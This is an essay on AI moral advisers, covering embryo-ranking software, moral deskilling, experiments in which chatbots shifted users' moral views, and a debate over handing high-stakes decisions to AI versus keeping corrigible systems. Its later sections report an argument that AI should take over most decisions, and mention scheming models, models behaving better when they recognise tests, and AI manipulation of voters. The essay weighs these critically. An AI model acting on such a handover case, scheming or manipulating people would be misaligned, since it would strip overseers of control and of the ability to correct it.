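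Other people can sometimes notice a loss that the person affected doesn't. A man deaf from birth doesn't know what hearing is like, but he knows that other people hear. An edited girl might learn from an unedited friend that she lets people cheat her. If a whole generation had the edit, nobody her age could tell her. A cap on licences would leave unedited people for comparison, as well as limiting the damage.

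The best evidence would come from people who can return to their earlier state. The hot-tempered man could take his pill for six months, stop for two, and record his opinion of it in both periods. If he approved of the pill while taking it and still approved after his temper came back, the pill's effect on his standards could not easily explain his approval. An embryo edit can't be paused in this way. Even if doctors could one day restore an edited adult's aggression, she might refuse, and they would have to respect her refusal even though the edit may have caused it.

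### Software that ranks embryos

Some fertility clinics already use AI to help choose which embryos to implant. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* (Koplin, Johnston and colleagues, 2024) examines this practice. The software analyses time-lapse images or videos of embryos and predicts their quality from how they look and develop. Other tools are designed to predict whether an embryo has the right number of chromosomes. These systems don't change embryos, and clinics use them to achieve a successful pregnancy rather than to select for any kind of character.

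Embryologists currently use the software's predictions alongside their own grading, though the software could eventually replace that grading. Koplin and colleagues cite early evidence that it can outperform embryologists and assess embryos faster and more consistently. They assume for the sake of argument that the tools are accurate and useful, but add that this may need more research. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, a review of the field, warns that developers often train these models on past records from a single centre, so the models may be less reliable for other patients and laboratories.

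An embryologist can see the images that go in and the prediction that comes out, but usually not how the model got from one to the other. Developers can instead build a simpler model that people can follow, though it may be less accurate. They can also build a simpler model that imitates the original, but this doesn't truly explain what the original is doing. The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine, since doctors prescribe lithium without knowing how it stabilises mood. His argument is persuasive when doctors can measure the outcomes they care about. Clinics can count pregnancies and births, so they can check this software much better than the board could check a moral adviser.

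Patients can often inspect even less. Koplin and colleagues say it is unclear how many clinics tell patients about the software or let them refuse it. They argue that clinics should respect a patient's strong objection even if staff find it unreasonable, as doctors do when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. Monash University's *Ethical concerns over AI choosing which embryos may be born* reports that several Australian clinics have begun to introduce these tools, and gives the group's view that patients should be told and ideally be able to opt out. Opting out may be impossible at a clinic with no embryologist available to grade by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* warns that even patients who have a choice may feel pressure to accept a ranking whose limits they don't fully understand.

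The Monash group does not think the software dehumanises embryos, since embryologists also choose them by appearance. It is more concerned about responsibility for the choice. Clinics could leave the final decision to an embryologist, but people tend to give too much weight to automated advice. If the software were consistently better than the embryologist, she might even have a duty to follow it, and blaming her for the result would then seem perverse.

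Parents' later approval would not show whether the software had chosen well either, because parents become attached to the child they have, and most would be glad of that child whichever embryo the software had selected. The child herself would not have been born if it had selected another, so as long as her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the choice harmed her, even if the other embryo would have become a healthier child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

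Clinics therefore have to use statistics to look for mistakes. Koplin and colleagues warn that a model might perform worse for some ethnic groups, or tend to recommend embryos of one sex. Suppose software raised the share of boys from 50% to 55%. No parent could detect this, and a clinic with 100 births could easily attribute it to chance. Among 1,000 births, a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but someone would have to think of counting the boys to notice it.

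The harm from a mistake also depends on how the clinic uses the ranking. Polyakov, Rozen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Novel embryo selection strategies* that clinics may use new techniques to decide which embryo to implant first, but should not discard embryos because of an unproven prediction. If the top-ranked embryo doesn't lead to a pregnancy, the parents can still try one that the software ranked lower, if the clinic has kept it.

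### What the rules are based on

Current rules are stricter about more ambitious ways of choosing or changing children. In the many countries that ban making babies from edited embryos, a real board could not consider the company's application.

Those bans, like the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's advice against polygenic screening for disease, respond largely to poor evidence and medical danger. Better science could weaken both objections. Researchers might learn to edit a target gene in every cell of an embryo without changing any other gene, and long studies might show that polygenic scores predict disease well. But better prediction would not answer the society's objection to choosing nonmedical traits. A regulator concerned only with poor evidence and medical danger would have no objection left once an edit to reduce aggression became medically safe. It would still have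 no way of telling whether the people who grew up with the edit were right to be pleased with it.

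## What does relying on AI moral advice do to people's own judgement?

An AI moral adviser can change the people who use it without directly altering their genes or brains. If the licensing board agreed with its adviser more often every year, the adviser might have persuaded the members, or they might have stopped thinking hard enough to notice its mistakes. In the second case, they may lose the skill of forming good opinions through lack of practice.

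### Losing a skill by not using it

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice. In *Moral deskilling and upskilling in a new machine age*, Vallor (2015) compares it to the effect of automation in twentieth-century factories, which made the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans less valuable while new engineering and office jobs called for new skills. Green credits Vallor with the idea in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, and expects people who let AI make decisions for them to become worse at moral decisions unless they make an effort to prevent it.

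Relying on AI moral advice may weaken people's own judgement, because people learn to judge well by judging repeatedly in suitable conditions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, quote Vallor's view that acting morally takes "considerable interpretive effort" and close attention to what matters in a situation. A board member makes that effort whenever she reads an application, decides which facts are important and defends her vote. If an AI adviser does this for her, she loses practice, and her ability and motivation may weaken. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai compare her to a driver who always follows satellite navigation, citing research in which habitual users became worse at finding their own way. If the adviser then breaks down, she is no better at judging than before she had it, and she may be worse.

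Suppose the board receives 200 applications a year and, to save time, lets the system decide the 180 routine ones and keeps the 20 hardest. New members used to learn on routine cases, so after a decade most of the board may never have decided one.

Persson and Savulescu argue openly for changing people's motives. Deskilling would weaken people's moral judgement without anyone having proposed it, including the judgement they need to oversee the AI adviser. In the earlier calculation, a board that judged correctly 70% of the time and could veto the system's approvals could accept up to a 50% chance that the system was misaligned. If lack of practice reduced that accuracy to 60%, the limit would fall to about 28%. If the members did no better than a coin toss, the limit would be 14%, the same as with no veto.

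Deskilling can also make delegation look wiser than it was. As the board's own judgement got worse, the board would lose less by letting the system decide, so it would have more reason to depend on the system even though the system was no safer.

One reason to doubt this is that practice improves a skill mainly when people find out how they did. A machinist sees when a part doesn't fit, but a board member may never learn that she licensed the wrong edit. Twenty years of practice may have made her more confident without making her more accurate, in which case she has less skill to lose by relying on AI. She does get feedback on some parts of her job, though. A mother can tell her that she has misunderstood why the family applied, and a colleague can point to a footnote she missed. Deskilling is therefore probably a greater threat to noticing and explaining than to the final weighing of reasons.

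People might also use the time they save to develop other skills. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai reply that moral skill is valuable in itself, unlike map-reading, so becoming a better cook or driver couldn't make up for losing it. Their reply is fair for skills like cooking, but it doesn't apply to a board member who stops summarising studies and spends her afternoons talking to families, because she may become better at moral judgement. But *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) predicts that machine expertise, or something that resembles it, will look like an increasingly convenient substitute for human wisdom, and warns that automation may no longer lead to richer kinds of work as it did in the past. A government that bought the system to save money may not pay board members to spend the saved time with families.

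### How far advice moves people

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot with fixed moral principles changes users' moral views. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which they define as keeping to moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest overall well-being.

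In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, in about 50 exchanges per person, and judged it again after the discussion. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

Counting utilitarian answers would not have been enough, because a person may accept a harmful act out of concern for the greater good or because they don't much mind harming people. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a method that estimates two inclinations separately. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces a greater benefit, so the two moral theories disagree. In the other ten the benefit is too small, and both theories reject the harm. Let C be the share of dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm when the theories agree, and I the share in which they reject it when the theories disagree. In the standard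 version of the method, the utilitarian inclination U and the deontological inclination D are:

U = C − I

D = I ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects the harm in nine of ten cases where the theories agree and in four of ten where they disagree has a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Straight after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, both large differences. Two weeks later they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73. Measured from their starting points, people kept about 70% of the deontological shift and 80% of the utilitarian one.

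Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That is plausible, but everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their previous answers. The experiment also lacked a control group that never talked to a chatbot, but repetition alone would not explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

The second experiment, with 274 American participants, did include a control group. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher in deontological inclination, and people who talked to the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher in utilitarian inclination. These differences were about as large as one would expect from the first experiment. The deontological chatbot also made people less utilitarian. Participants then rated 11 policies they hadn't discussed with a chatbot, including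 compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that by making people more deontological, the deontological chatbot reduced their willingness to vote for each of the 11. On a seven-point scale, the estimated drop was half a point for abortion rights and about a quarter of a point for gun restrictions. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

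These policies appeal to opposite political camps, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people left or right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it made them more reluctant to approve anything new that might violate a moral rule. The estimates are less certain than the shifts in inclination, because they assume nothing else explains why more deontological people disliked the policies. If the estimates are right, a licensing board could become less willing to approve edits after months of talking to its adviser about data protection and staff discipline.

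Ordinary chatbots may have weaker effects than the one Lyu and colleagues used, because they instructed theirs to argue from a single theory, while a typical model changes its moral answers under pressure.

### Distrusting the adviser and following it

People say they don't want a machine's moral advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. They trusted the adviser less if they believed it was an AI system, even when it gave the same advice as a human. They were also less willing to rely on it in future and would have blamed someone more for following it. Even when they agreed with the AI adviser, they expected to disagree with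 it later more than with a human. The effect on trust was reliable but small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust that other factors didn't explain.

A later experiment tested 377 people's trust in four advisers. The advisers considered whether a man should kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing five others. They then considered the same case with a woman making the choice, and with 1,000 lives at stake. People most trusted the adviser that always said no, even over one that changed its answer only when 1,000 lives were at stake. They least trusted the one that changed its answer only for the woman. Nearly half picked the adviser that always said yes as the most likely to be AI.

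A developer could therefore gain the board's trust by building an adviser that never makes exceptions, whether or not its advice was good. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people also expect a more intelligent AI system to be more moral, though not more moral than humans. If so, some of the distrust may fade as the systems get better at things other than ethics.

Even people who distrust AI moral advice may still be influenced by it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 participants advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a man who has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 should sell it online for $300 instead. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that a philosopher with a PhD had written it. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points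 more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the chatbot, but the researchers couldn't detect a difference in how much the two influenced their answers.

A second experiment, with 490 people, gave some participants good reason to doubt the adviser. One group first used a chatbot that gave useful answers. The other used one that told a person with lazy teammates to hold interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants, and they rated it very poorly. Both groups then read the same advice about a dilemma they had already answered. Selfish and altruistic advice moved answers about 24 points apart after the useful chatbot and about 29 points after the absurd one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

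In a third experiment, Landes, Francis and Everett tested whether people were responding to good arguments, which are just as good when they come from a bad adviser. They gave 663 people selfish advice and varied the reasons. One version gave sensible reasons for selling the laptop online, and another recommended selling it online but only restated the dilemma. Both made answers more selfish, with no significant difference between them. A third version, which claimed that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell too cheaply, made answers about seven points less selfish.

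Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough. This fits the results, but so do other explanations. Everyone already knew why a man might want an extra $100, so spelling out the reasons could add little. The reported averages also imply a shift of about ten points with sensible reasons and seven without, so the study may have missed a modest benefit from reasons. Reasons might matter more in an application for embryo editing, where few people could work them out for themselves.

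The participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. People who read sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but they didn't change their answers significantly more than people who read none. Most participants in the third experiment denied that the advice had affected their answer. A board would therefore learn little by asking its members whether they were relying too much on the system.

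### Changed opinions and lost skill

None of these experiments measured moral deskilling. They recorded people's answers to questions on which thoughtful people disagree, and a person can change her answers while becoming better at defending them. Students who take a good course on utilitarianism may become more utilitarian, but we don't usually say they have lost the ability to judge.

The third laptop experiment comes closest, because it suggests that people may take a recommendation without using the reasons given for it. Anyone who did this every day would skip the practice that Vallor thinks moral skill requires. But each participant did it once or twice, and nobody tested them afterwards. Landes, Francis and Everett suspect that the effects they found may be short-lived.

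*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, lists signs that a user is handing over value judgements. The user may repeatedly ask whether they are a good person or were wrong, act on the answer to "What should I do?" without evaluating it, or be unable to go ahead with a personal decision without consulting the AI system. The study also looks for cases where a chatbot writes something that ought to express the user's own values, such as a message to a partner or an ethically charged professional document, with little contribution from the user. A board member who had the system write the reasons for her vote would fit this description.

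These are signs of reliance, which is the proposed cause of deskilling, but they don't prove that deskilling has happened. A user who asks a chatbot about every quarrel may never have been good at handling quarrels, and another may ask because she wants to improve.

To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test people without the adviser, before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who never had it. They could randomly assign trainee board members to work with or without an adviser for a year, then have everyone assess new applications without one. Researchers would count how many noticed that a trial had recorded only assaults reported to the police, and how many could apply a reason from one case to a similar one. They would also check whether irrelevant details, such as the company's name, changed people's votes. Someone who had only changed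 their mind about embryo editing could still do as well as before, while someone who had lost skill would miss more flaws in the evidence, whichever way they voted. A second test after a few months of unaided work would show whether those who did worse were only out of practice.

### What different advisers leave to their users

Philosophers have designed AI advisers meant to keep people judging for themselves. In Giubilini and Savulescu's 2018 proposal, which Landes, Voinea and Uszkai describe, the user first chooses a framework of values. Moral experts set some limits in advance so that nobody can program the system to recommend atrocities. The system then gathers facts, watches for biases and other conditions that might distort the user's judgement, and recommends what best fits her values. For example, a board member might tell it to give children's freedom priority over small gains in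 public safety. It would read the application, warn her that nine hours of meetings might be affecting her judgement, and recommend a vote.

She keeps her choice of values and the final decision, but she gets little practice in applying her values to the case, because the system does most of this for her. It may also hide how it applied them. For example, "freedom" could mean being able to leave home safely or being able to lose one's temper, and the edit might increase one and reduce the other. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai expect users to feel that their moral work is over once they have entered their values. Users may find it especially easy to defer to a system they think is only repeating their own views.

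This design could also keep a user's moral views immature. People often discover what they value by meeting cases that their principles handle badly. Peter, the man from Karen Jones's example who recognised only blatant sexism, would set up his adviser with the same blind spot. Its recommendations would seem right to him, and he would have less reason to listen to the women who disagreed. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that such advisers are designed as if their users were mature moral thinkers who at most need help with self-control or working out consequences. The limits set by experts would have a similar effect on everyone, because they would preserve whatever the experts believed at the time.

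Relying on an AI adviser can weaken people's judgement, but it doesn't have to. If the adviser told a board member that, by her own criteria, she should license an edit that made children unable to refuse an order, she might be horrified and change the criteria. An adviser that applies a principle more consistently than people do can expose the principle's flaws. This works only if she is still paying enough attention to notice them, so the board should make members revisit their criteria regularly and explain them to someone who disagrees.

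SocrAI, the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers designed, questions the user, points out possible biases and suggests how to carry out a decision. It doesn't recommend a vote or ask the user to enter her values. It asks, for example, why she considers a reason the best one, and whether she knows that a word has other meanings. If a member called the edit "unnatural", it might ask whether she would say the same of a vaccine.

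Of the designs discussed here, this one gives the user the most practice, because she has to produce both the reasons and the answer. It also makes no recommendation, and in the laptop experiment a recommendation was enough to influence people even without reasons. But its questions can still steer her, for instance if it always asks about the victims of violence and never about the child, and she can't see why it chose those questions. The chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also influenced people through conversation, though they argued openly for a theory.

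It is doubtful that people would keep using it as intended. A board member may tire of being asked "Why?" repeatedly and turn to a general-purpose chatbot, which will tell her how to vote if she asks. She could also treat the questions as hints. "Are you sure you want to grant this?" sounds like advice to refuse, and she could follow it without answering the question.

In 2023, Volkman and Gabriels suggested replacing the single Socratic partner with several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of moral thought. The user might get the objection that the child can't consent from a Kantian one, and a question about what place anger has in a good life from an Aristotelian one. When their answers conflict, she can't defer to all of them, so she has to think about which is right. Using several also keeps one tradition's assumptions from becoming fixed unnoticed, because the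 others can challenge them. Lyu and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since each of their two chatbots moved people towards its own theory. But they didn't test whether talking to both would make people more thoughtful or only bring them closer to their original views.

One company might run all the interlocutors on the same model, in which case they would share its errors and differ mainly in vocabulary. Someone also has to choose the traditions, and users would not notice if one they had never heard of was left out. People could easily get round the design by always returning to whichever interlocutor agreed with them, or by following the majority. A board that reported "four of our five advisers favoured refusal" would be treating the debate as a recommendation.

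Landes, Voinea and Uszkai are more concerned with how the user treats the advice than with its form. They distinguish "authority machines", whose advice people are meant to accept, from "inspiration machines", which help people see something for themselves. Their example is a man who could either tell a friend that it is raining or point at the window and let her look. They favour the Socratic assistant and iSAGE, a proposed system that would study a person's past decisions and show her what they imply about her values. An inspiration machine may state a conclusion, provided the user treats it as something to examine.

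That makes the intended use part of the design, and it is the part designers control least. Users will stop thinking if they see the machine as an authority and ignore it if they see it as a joke. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai admit that it is hard to make people take a machine seriously without making them obey it, and that assistants are usually built to make life easier. The laptop experiments, which Landes later ran with Francis and Everett, add to the concern, because participants could have examined the advice but seem mostly to have checked that it wasn't absurd.

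iSAGE could also hold people to their past selves. If a board member had always voted for the applicant, it might tell her that she values parental choice, when in fact she had been avoiding arguments. Its designers want it to track values as they change, but she would have to tell it that her past votes were a poor guide.

The board could make the sealed-advice trial permanent and have members write down their reasons as well as their votes before they see the advice. This would give them practice in judging for themselves and a record of how often they changed their minds and why. It wouldn't stop them from deferring to the advice afterwards. In the second and third laptop experiments, the advice still influenced people who had already given an answer.

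The board could also choose 20 of its 200 applications at random each year, decide them without the adviser, and mix in a few invented applications that each have a serious flaw in a footnote. Suppose all nine members read 20 of these invented applications over several years and caught the flaw in 108 of the 180 readings. If they later caught it in only 81 of 180 similar readings, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The board would then know that its members were noticing less, but it would still have to find out whether the adviser was the cause.

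## If human judgement is flawed, should AI take over the largest moral decisions?

A licensing board can stop using an AI adviser next year, but it would be much harder to undo a handover, the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should aim for a handover anyway, once the systems are good enough. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under this pseudonym while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. After a handover, AI systems would vote on the company's application, control the law on embryo editing, and decide how to use the resources of space and how to treat conscious computer programs, if there ever are any.

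### The case for handover

Persson and Savulescu want to improve human motives because they think those motives are no longer adequate for the technology people have. Bentham's Bulldog also has a low opinion of human motives, but he would change who makes the decisions. He argues that evolution gave people only a limited degree of each virtue. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, so he sees much less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous these systems could become. He thinks today's models are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had coherent enough preferences to be president, he suspects he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

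He also expects machines to become far more competent and much faster. A civilisation with superintelligent machines would have to divide resources in space without wasting them on rivalry, and stop small groups from using weapons that could threaten everyone. Some of these decisions might have to be made faster than a person can think.

The prediction about competence is plausible, at least for work whose results people can measure. The claim about virtue has weaker support. Developers reward models for kind and thoughtful answers, so such answers are only modest evidence of how a model would behave with real power.

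His strongest argument comes from history. He quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that many past societies, if any, avoided oppressing people for their race, sex or religion, fighting needless wars and routinely torturing prisoners. It would be very suspicious if ours were the first to make no enormous moral mistake. One possible mistake is neglecting the suffering of wild animals, who make up almost all sentient beings. Most people have never thought about whether this suffering matters. People could neglect digital minds in the same way, and these might one day vastly outnumber us.

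Good advice might not be enough to prevent such mistakes, because people tend to ignore moral advice that requires them to give something up. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People have already made many of the moral changes they found easy, so they would probably dislike an AI adviser's most important recommendations. This is a serious objection to any arrangement that leaves the final decision to people, including a human veto.

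Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems that change their values in response to good arguments. He opposes machines that would preserve today's values forever, which he says would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. He considers three possible futures. In the best, the world follows the correct values. In the second, it follows a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the third, nobody steers it towards any moral goal, which is what he expects without a handover to AI. He guesses that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of the best future, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the compromise.

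Those guesses have drastic implications. If human control is worth less than 1% of the best future, a handover to AI would be the better bet even with a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of a worthless one. But a failed handover could be much worse than worthless. If it caused suffering a tenth as bad as the best future is good, a handover would need about a 10% chance of success to break even. Nobody has evidence for any of these numbers. Enormous stakes also seemed to justify almost anything in the argument for compulsory moral enhancement. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend such a gamble, and he sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand over most critical decisions.

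### Checking the six conditions

The systems should be aligned, with strong evidence that they are not scheming (secretly pursuing aims of their own). They should be good at philosophy, interested in moral truth, and willing to revise their values, but their preferences should stay stable unless they have a good reason to change them. They should be immensely more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions. They should also have made good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company, and then spent some time advising people on high-stakes ones.

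Intelligence and practical success are the easiest things to check about an AI system. But the results of a company run by AI mostly show whether the system can make money. The system could run a profitable shipping firm for ten years without having to decide how much an animal's pain matters.

Researchers can test coherence by asking the same moral question in different words or months apart. Current models do badly on some of these tests, and Bentham's Bulldog agrees that they lack consistent and stable preferences.

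Alignment is harder. He would accept evidence that a system stays friendly in important situations where it could misbehave, or research on its internal workings that reveals its motives. But models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, and no test can give a system a real opportunity to rule the world, which it would first have after the handover. He expects researchers to find out fairly soon after advanced AI arrives whether they have solved alignment, partly because a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill or disempower everyone, so in 500 years people will either know the answer or be dead. But people deciding whether to hand over moral decisions need the answer beforehand.

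His wish for systems that revise their values makes the problem worse, because after the handover the systems might govern by different values from the ones people inspected. A reader on Forethought's site asked why an AI system aligned with human values would accept a moral truth that contradicted them, and whether accepting it would make the system misaligned. One answer is that the system should aim at what is right instead of what people currently value. But then its agreement with people today is weak evidence of what it will do once it disagrees with them.

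*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) studies how evolutionary debunking arguments might change an AI system's values. These arguments hold that natural selection shaped some or all of our values without tracking moral truth, so we are not justified in holding those values. Some of these arguments might be good. But a system that learns to reject prejudice against outsiders because it comes from tribal instincts might then reject people's special concern for friends and family for the same reason.

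Dale and Saad think it is safer for a powerful system to change its values too little than too much. If it changes them too little, people may be able to correct it later, but a single bad change could make a safe system dangerous. Their view conflicts with wanting a ruler that follows moral arguments wherever they lead. A system could safely explore radical moral ideas if people could still stop it from acting on them, but then it would be closer to an adviser than a ruler.

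Because all six conditions must hold, the doubts about each also compound. If inspectors were 90% sure of each condition and the doubts were independent, the chance that all six held would be 53%. Even with 98% confidence in each, it would be 89%.

When a reader doubted that AI systems could reason morally, Bentham's Bulldog replied that his claim is conditional and that people should hand over decisions if they have guarantees. That claim can be true even if nobody ever obtains the guarantees. But in his essay he also expects that having "some upgraded version of Claude" make high-stakes decisions would be an improvement even if no AI system can work out the right answers in ethics. This bolder claim would drop the condition that is hardest to verify, and people would need some other reason to trust the system's moral judgement.

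### Asking the machine whether it is right

Bentham's Bulldog suggests finding out whether AI systems are good at philosophy by designing tests and asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better than the best people. He also wants systems that sometimes hold moral views people don't hold, so philosophers might have to approve a system whose conclusions they reject. They could do that, since university teachers sometimes give high marks to essays they disagree with, but a brilliant essay can get a high mark even if its conclusion is false.

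Suppose a system passes and concludes, after long reflection, that people should give up some practice they value. It may have discovered a moral truth or only developed a preference of its own. He proposes asking the system which it is, assuming that a system able to discover moral truths could also work out whether there are any. On his proposal, the system should follow moral truths if they exist, and otherwise act like a parliament of the theories people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, if half of people would want to maximise total welfare, that theory would get half the seats.

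Asking the system whether its conclusion is objectively right would add very little. A system that had found a moral truth would sincerely say yes, and so would one that had mistaken a quirk of its training for a moral truth. If each said yes 95% of the time, the answer wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, reports a similar concern from the philosophers Klincewicz and Frank. An AI adviser that assumes there are objective moral facts, but has no reliable way of finding them, may treat a bias as a fact. Lu also observes that most current language models describe themselves as pluralists, meaning that they accept several universal moral values that must sometimes be balanced against one another. He attributes this to training, which gives models certain principles and rewards them for pleasing users. Such a model's answer to whether morality is objective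 would mainly reflect its training.

A system's confidence would count for more if it had a proven record in ethics, but such a record is hard to establish because moral advice is hard to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but he still thinks AI systems are reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, to do good philosophy.

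In a discussion on Forethought's site about how people could become more confident in AI systems, one participant suggests testing the systems on questions whose answers people are already confident of but cannot check independently. Another replies that correct answers are not enough, and that people should also examine the norms the systems follow in their reasoning. But a good system should correct people's confident mistakes, and a test that treats their confident opinions as correct would count those corrections as errors.

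A historical test might do better. Developers could train a system only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. Some people already thought so then, but the system would have to reach a conclusion that most of the authors in its training data did not share. Success would show that a system can improve on the moral views in its training data, but not that it can find the mistakes we are still making, because we would be grading it by our own views.

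### Keeping decisions about values

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a plan with a more limited goal. Redwood expects that avoiding reliance on AI systems will become increasingly impractical. It considers letting these systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing urgent dangers and choosing strategy. People would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

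For this to work, the systems would have to remain corrigible. Redwood Research defines a corrigible system as one that obeys a designated group of people, is honest with them, lets them change its instructions and doesn't manipulate them. The alternative is a system that directly pursues good outcomes, much as Bentham's Bulldog proposes. Redwood considers this substantially worse by default because it brings extra difficulties and risks. A corrigible system can be wrong about ethics without permanently imposing its mistakes on everyone.

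The two plans also disagree about how intelligent the systems should be. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to systems vastly more intelligent than humans. Redwood Research would rely on systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, since more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. So the intelligence Bentham's Bulldog requires would make it harder to check that the systems are aligned, which he also requires. People might get round this by trusting weaker systems first and letting them help check their successors, which is part of Redwood's plan, but the first systems would still have to be trustworthy enough to begin the process.

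If that first step goes well, Redwood Research thinks the systems have perhaps a greater than 90% chance of then managing the risks successfully, even with only about a month's lead over less careful developers. This is a rough guess, and most of the discussion assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming. Redwood would much prefer more time, and says it is very uncertain how to estimate whether relying on the systems would go well. It adds that if time were short enough, a desperate attempt might make sense even with systems that were probably scheming. People would then be relying on systems they had no good reason to trust, because the alternatives were worse.

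Decisions about values would be difficult to separate from responses to urgent dangers. Suppose the systems must prevent terrorists from releasing an engineered plague. They might propose closer surveillance, restrictions on DNA-making machines, or a compulsory drug that reduces aggression. Choosing among these requires a view about how much privacy, research or capacity for anger people should give up for safety. If the systems chose the drug, it would change the motives of the people who later made the long-run decisions. Redwood's plan would therefore need a rule that treated any use of human-shaping technologies as a decision about values, however urgent the danger.

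Even a system that respected this rule would have to interpret it in new situations. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic argues that philosophers help people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that AI systems will have to do a lot of this too. Suppose a law allows embryo editing only to prevent disease. A system might have to decide whether an inherited tendency to violent rage is a disease. It might be one if disease means anything that shortens life, but might not if disease means an organ working badly.

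Carlsmith suspects that some questions like this, especially in ethics, have no objectively correct answer. People may still care whether a system extends their concepts in ways they would endorse, even if they can't describe those ways precisely. A superintelligent system would probably know how people would extend a concept, but Carlsmith is more worried about whether it would be disposed to extend it that way. Ethics also provides no empirical feedback that developers could use to correct the system. People may disagree about how to extend a concept, and he leaves open whose way a system should follow.

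Bentham's Bulldog replies to a related worry by comparing moral reflection to finding out that a drink is poisoned. If you would refuse the drink after learning more, you have a reason to refuse it now. This holds for the drink because you already wanted to stay alive, and the new information only showed you how. But moral reflection might change what you want. A parent who values a child's independence could be led, one plausible step at a time, to value only the child's contentment. She would then endorse a conclusion that might have horrified her at the start of the conversation.

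Manipulation is Carlsmith's most urgent example. If people are to keep the decisions about values, the systems that inform them must not manipulate them. Someone therefore has to work out what counts as manipulation when a system can predict which true facts, in which order, would change a voter's mind. If a system used a slightly different definition of manipulation, people could remain formally in charge while the system made most of their decisions. Even fairly simple chatbots have shifted people's moral views in experiments.

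Many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, don't take subtle philosophy to recognise. Carlsmith suggests building systems that reliably avoid these, and then using those systems to help with harder philosophical questions. He doesn't conclude that developers must first solve ethics, and he rejects the idea that they need to build systems people could trust as dictators of the universe. People often get philosophical questions wrong, but he thinks the mistakes are disastrous only if they commit people to a bad course permanently. That is a strong reason to prefer Redwood's goal to a handover, since people who keep the long-run decisions can still discover a mistake and change course.

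### From human failure to rule by machine

Human failings don't show that machines judge better, but they do affect how much risk is worth taking in a handover. Suppose, in the earlier formula for delegation, that continued human control is worth 0, a good handover 100 and a disastrous one −1,000. A handover would then be worthwhile if the chance of disaster were below about 9%. If human control were worth −100, because people neglect animals and fight needless wars, the limit would rise to about 18%.

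Human failings also make a disastrous handover more likely, because people have to build and choose the machine. Redwood Research imagines a company leader who would accept a 30% chance of AI takeover for a much better chance of being the one to build superintelligence. It also expects that a company might train a system to be less honest if the system kept raising embarrassing facts about the company. So poor human judgement might double the risk of disaster worth accepting in a handover, but triple the actual risk. Anyone who argues for a handover because humans are unfit to judge should count both effects.

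AI systems could also learn people's moral errors more directly. Dale and Saad argue that humanity's moral record makes it doubtful that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all, since such alignment could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They add that if developers handle evolutionary debunking arguments badly, the systems may inherit the resulting errors. A model trained on people's writing and ratings could similarly learn their indifference to wild animals. It might overcome this indifference by reflecting, as some people have, but it would have learned its habits of reasoning from people too.

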